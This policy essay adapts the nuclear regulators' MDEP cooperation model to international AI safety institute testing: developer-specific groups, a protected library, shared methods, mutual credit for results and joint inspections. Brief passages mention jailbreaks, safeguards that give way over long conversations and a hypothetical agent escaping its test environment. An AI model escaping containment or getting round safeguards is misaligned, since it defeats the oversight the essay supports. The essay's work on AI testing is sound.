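An MDEP design group worked because its reactor changed little for years. The EPR group first met formally in January 2008 and closed almost 14 years later, in November 2021. AI models don't last nearly as long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

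The EPR group lasted about a hundred times as long as a typical model now stays in first place. The AP1000 group published its position on squib valves 22 months after its first meeting. At the recent rate, the leading AI model would change about 13 times in that period.

These figures exaggerate the problem a little, since a company goes on selling a model after a competitor overtakes it. Release dates are a better guide to how quickly a review becomes outdated. According to Epoch AI's table, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 by the end of the following May, at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days. A group set up to review one of these models would barely have had time for two meetings before the next one was released.

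A group could instead follow one developer. Its specialists would learn how the company builds its safeguards, what its earlier models could do and whom to call there, and they could agree on tests before the next model existed. The EPR group did something similar on a smaller scale when it followed four or five versions of one reactor. Authorities also need time to build trust in each other. World Nuclear News' *Canada-US-UK regulatory cooperation* reports that senior officials of the three countries' nuclear regulators said this about their own joint work, and that sharing technical information had helped to speed up assessments. Institutes that first met when a model arrived would not have time to build that trust.

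Not every release would need a full review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers may need only basic access for a minor update, and much deeper access if a model's abilities have jumped. A developer group could decide which case applies, but it might decide wrongly, since testing is meant to find abilities that nobody expected. To reduce that risk, it could run a short set of automatic tests on every release and start a full review if the scores rose by more than an agreed amount.

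### A library without the most dangerous documents

MDEP's library worked because national laws protected trade secrets and only a limited group could read each document. The NEA called the library essential for sharing research and the regulators' own recalculations.

AI institutes could copy most of this. But they often hold a developer's information under a private agreement that may not allow them to pass it on, so each agreement would have to name the other members of the group. Their library could then use protections that Charnock and colleagues found in other industries, such as accounts that expire, access limited to what a person's job requires, and reading rooms on the company's premises. They also mention that a tester who works on several companies' models may unintentionally carry what she learned at one of them to a competitor. The separate areas in MDEP's library reduced this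 risk for documents, but not for what specialists remember.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for reactors, because the tests themselves can be dangerous. A leaked method for getting a model to explain how to make a pathogen could hurt anybody, while a leaked valve drawing would hurt the vendor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve national security information that could leak to a partner country. MDEP offers little help with this problem, because it dealt mainly with accidents and left protection against attackers mostly to each country.

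Institutes can often share a result without sharing the test. According to FedScoop, Scale AI has run about 30 models on its secret chemistry questions and published their overall accuracy, which was generally about 50 percent and about 67 percent for the best models. A foreign institute can learn something from these scores, but without seeing the questions it can't judge whether they are good, and would have to trust whoever wrote them.

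An AI library could therefore hold test software, settings, questions to the developer and general findings, with a closed area for each developer's unreleased models. It would exclude working jailbreaks and test questions about weapons. If a second institute needed a test that uses this material, the institute that owns the test could run it on the second institute's behalf or invite one of its specialists to watch.

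Governments could also share findings over intelligence channels, as Britain and Canada plan to do through the Five Eyes alliance. But only four of the ten members of the institutes' network belong to the alliance. Japan, Singapore, France, South Korea, Kenya and the European Union would not receive the findings they might need most.

### Common positions on how to test

Agreeing on common methods is the easiest part to transfer, and the institutes have already begun. In the 2024 pilot, differences in the instructions the institutes gave the model affected its scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* lists other choices that can change a result, including the exact version of the model, the computers it runs on, the randomness of its answers and the limit on their length. It suggests that institutes write down their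 methods before they start and agree on how to report negative results.

The network's July 2026 guidance is the closest thing to a common position. The network could also record, as MDEP did, who supported each text, who had no objection and who disagreed. Vendors learned something useful about Indian rules from India's footnote to MDEP's position on data communication. A developer can't get that kind of information from a list of general points that everyone accepts.

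A position should probably fix how institutes run a test rather than which test they run, because good tests soon become too easy for the strongest models. The British institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest cyberattack test. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it in just over five hours without human help, and the institute wrote that it was "solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). The test no longer measures the limits of the strongest models, but it can still show whether weaker ones are catching up.

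This is also a good reason to share the work of building tests. If three institutes each spend five months on a different test and then exchange them, each gets three tests for five months' work. MDEP did not need to do this because the physics of a pipe break stayed the same from one review to the next.

### Credit for another institute's results

Vogtle could use Chinese test results because the reactors were alike and American staff could check the work. AI is better suited to sharing test results in one respect, because two copies of a model can be identical and no two reactors are. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the model's file changes, and give it to every institute. But an institute that reaches the model only over the internet can't calculate the fingerprint itself and has to trust the developer.

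But the public uses the model together with filters, instructions and tools that the company adds and may change at any time. The British institute ran Zero Energy with no human defenders and without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, so the result shows only what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in that setting. To find out what a customer could get the released product to do, an institute would also have to test the safeguards, and test them again after each change.

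AI institutes can safely rely on each other's evidence that a model is dangerous, but they should be much more careful with evidence that it is safe. If one institute gets a model to carry out a cyberattack, the ability exists, and other institutes can rely on the finding once they have seen the transcript. If an institute fails, it may not have tried hard enough. The British institute called its own findings on the two Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling". Reactor regulators mostly wanted to borrow reassuring findings, such as the finding that the parts inside the vessel did not vibrate too much.

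An AI version of MDEP's 21 preconditions could be short. An institute could rely on another's result if:

1. the fingerprint of the model is the same
2. the report states which safeguards were on and what tools the model had
3. the second institute can read the transcripts and repeat a sample of the test
4. the result lapses when the developer changes the model or the safeguards concerned

The third condition requires the developer to keep an old version available after a newer one replaces it. Charnock and colleagues recommend this so that others can repeat a test independently. Developers would have to pay for the computers, so they might agree to keep a version available for a few months, but probably not for the decades that a nuclear licensee keeps its records.

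Some governments already want to rely on others. After the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). A country without an institute can't meet the third condition, and would be in a weaker position than the UAE was with Korea's safety evaluation, because the UAE's regulator, FANR, could hire enough specialists to follow the Korean reasoning. Such a country could still employ a few specialists to read other institutes' reports closely and ask questions about them.

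### Inspecting developers together

Joint factory inspections worked because several countries bought parts from the same factory, regulators could insist on entry as a condition of sale, and their quality rules had much in common. The first condition clearly holds for AI, since a few companies sell to almost every country. Much of the testing also takes place inside these companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, so there is something to inspect. In November 2026 Anthropic itself pointed out a gap in current methods, which is that a model may refuse a dangerous request in a single question but give way over a longer conversation.

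Inspectors could ask for the records of a company's own tests, as the team at Valinox asked for records of heat treatment. They could check whether staff ran the tests they had planned, what staff did when a result was bad, and who could copy the model's files. These checks would require much less access to the model than a full evaluation. An inspection every six months or so would also suit the pace of releases better, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models.

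The other two conditions are mostly missing. Institutes usually have no right to enter, and there is no agreed quality standard like the one behind the Valinox inspection. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada will work on compatible standards so that each can recognise the other's security practices, but they are only starting. Some works in Hatz's review suggest that publicly supervised private auditors could check a company's management and security, while public bodies keep the safety-critical model tests. This would ease the shortage of government staff, though auditors paid by the company have a reason to be lenient.

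Since most leading developers are American, the American centre would be the natural host. But if the White House still wants American officials to test new models before the British institute does, the centre would probably not invite foreign inspectors early.

Institutes could begin by watching one another's tests. A foreign specialist who watched a British cyber test could report whether the controls that the AI Security Institute tightened after its 2026 incident now work. That report might make a developer more willing to hand over a model.

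### The parts side by side

| Part of MDEP | What made it work for reactors | Does AI testing have this? | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country decides | Regulators could refuse a licence | Mostly not, apart from the EU's powers | Separate decisions on government use, public warnings and, where the law allows, restrictions |
| A group for each design | The design stayed much the same for years | No, companies release new versions within months | A standing group for each developer |
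| Protected library | Laws on trade secrets and a limited circle of readers | Partly, but the tests can be dangerous too | Shared methods and findings, with weapons questions and jailbreaks kept out |
| Common positions | Similar questions in every review | Yes | Positions on how to run and report tests, with a record of who disagrees |
| Credit for foreign tests | Nearly identical plants, open records and visits | Yes for the model, often not for its safeguards | Credit for a named version, which lapses after a change |
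| Joint inspections | Right of entry and similar quality rules | Few rights of entry and no common standard yet | Institutes watch one another's tests first, then visit developers that agree |

### Three institutes and one unreleased model

Suppose a developer gives institutes in countries A, B and C access to a new model for two weeks before its release. The institutes want to test biology, cyberattacks and the safeguards. The figures below are invented. Each subject takes 20 person-weeks, so an institute that covered all three alone would need 60 person-weeks, or 30 people for the whole two weeks.

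1. **Preparation.** Months earlier, the three sign agreements with the developer that let them share what they learn. They run a public test on an open model, compare scores and correct their software until they know why any differences remain.
2. **Questions.** On the first day the developer hands over the model with its fingerprint and a description of the safeguards. The institutes combine their questions into one list, and all three get the answers.
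3. **Division.** A takes biology, B takes cyberattacks and C takes the safeguards. A keeps its biological questions secret but tells the others its scores and how it reached its conclusions.
4. **Checking.** Each institute repeats a fifth of one other institute's work, or as much of it as secrecy allows.
5. **Joint position.** The three publish a short text that names the version tested, the state of the safeguards and the main findings. B records "no objection" on biology because it has not seen the questions. C disagrees with a sentence in A's draft that calls the safeguards adequate.
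6. **Decisions.** C's government can restrict models by law and demands better safeguards first. B's has no such power and warns its electricity companies. A's allows its ministries to use the model.

With this division, each institute spends 20 person-weeks on its own subject and four on checking. If meetings and drafting take another six, the total is 30 person-weeks, or 15 people for two weeks, which is half what each would need alone. The arrangement saves work as long as coordination takes each institute less than 36 person-weeks. The time saved may matter more than the money, because an institute with 15 free specialists couldn't cover all three subjects in two weeks alone.

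The checks are weaker than they look. Suppose that B finds the model can complete 40 of 100 cyber tasks, and C repeats 20 tasks chosen at random. If C's methods are as good as B's, it should expect about eight successes, with a standard deviation of:

√(20 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 2.2

C would see 12 or more successes by luck alone about 6 percent of the time, so a score of 60 percent in the repeat would be a reason to investigate but would not prove that B had made a mistake. C would learn more by comparing its transcripts of the same 20 tasks with B's, which is how the pilot teams found the error in Singapore's mathematics score.

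A mistake in biology could do the most harm, and in this example biology gets the least checking. If A has missed something, B and C will miss it too. To reduce the risk, B and C could each send one security-cleared specialist to watch A's tests, as guests do at a witnessed factory inspection. If A refuses, B and C should treat its biology result as one institute's opinion and make that clear in the joint position.

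A two-week window also leaves little time to resolve disagreements. MDEP's groups could put off a difficult subject until the next meeting or write a technical report on it instead, but the institutes would have to either publish their disagreement or publish nothing. Publishing it seems better, since C's objection to the safeguards is the finding users most need to know.

### What the American and Chinese seats show

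The American and Chinese regulators both belonged to the EPR and AP1000 groups. China discussed problems at its own plants with the other members, and the NRC later accepted test results from China's Sanmen plant for reactors in Georgia. This is good evidence that rival governments can share detailed safety work for more than a decade.

The exchange between American and Chinese regulators over the AP1000 reactor is limited evidence that the two countries could test AI models together. Westinghouse had sold the AP1000 to China, so China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, already had the design documents for its own review, and an exchange with its American counterpart, the NRC, revealed relatively little. In frontier AI, by contrast, Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range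 of four to 14. American officials would fear that a joint test of an unreleased American model could help China close the gap, and China has no comparable advantage to offer in return.

Hatz also describes work by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that cooperation needs more trust when the technology is more complex, because each side risks revealing something sensitive. Cooperation on testing a model's ability to hack or design weapons would need a lot of trust.

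American and Chinese testers could also start with open-weight AI models. Several strong Chinese models are open-weight, including GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code in Epoch AI's table. Each side could download one and compare methods, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama 3.1, without showing the other an unreleased model. The testers could leave out weapons and hacking and test, for example, whether an agent stays within its instructions when a task takes many steps.

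The seven-month gap could also be a reason to share some warnings. If an American institute finds that a new kind of agent tends to escape from its test environment, Chinese developers may well face the same problem a few months later, and an accident in China could affect other countries. An American official might fairly object that sharing the technical fix would help a competitor build better agents, but that objection is weaker against sharing only the fact that the problem exists.

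For now there is no obvious place for such an exchange. China doesn't belong to the institutes' network, and neither government signed the November declaration, which describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). MDEP no longer brings the two together.
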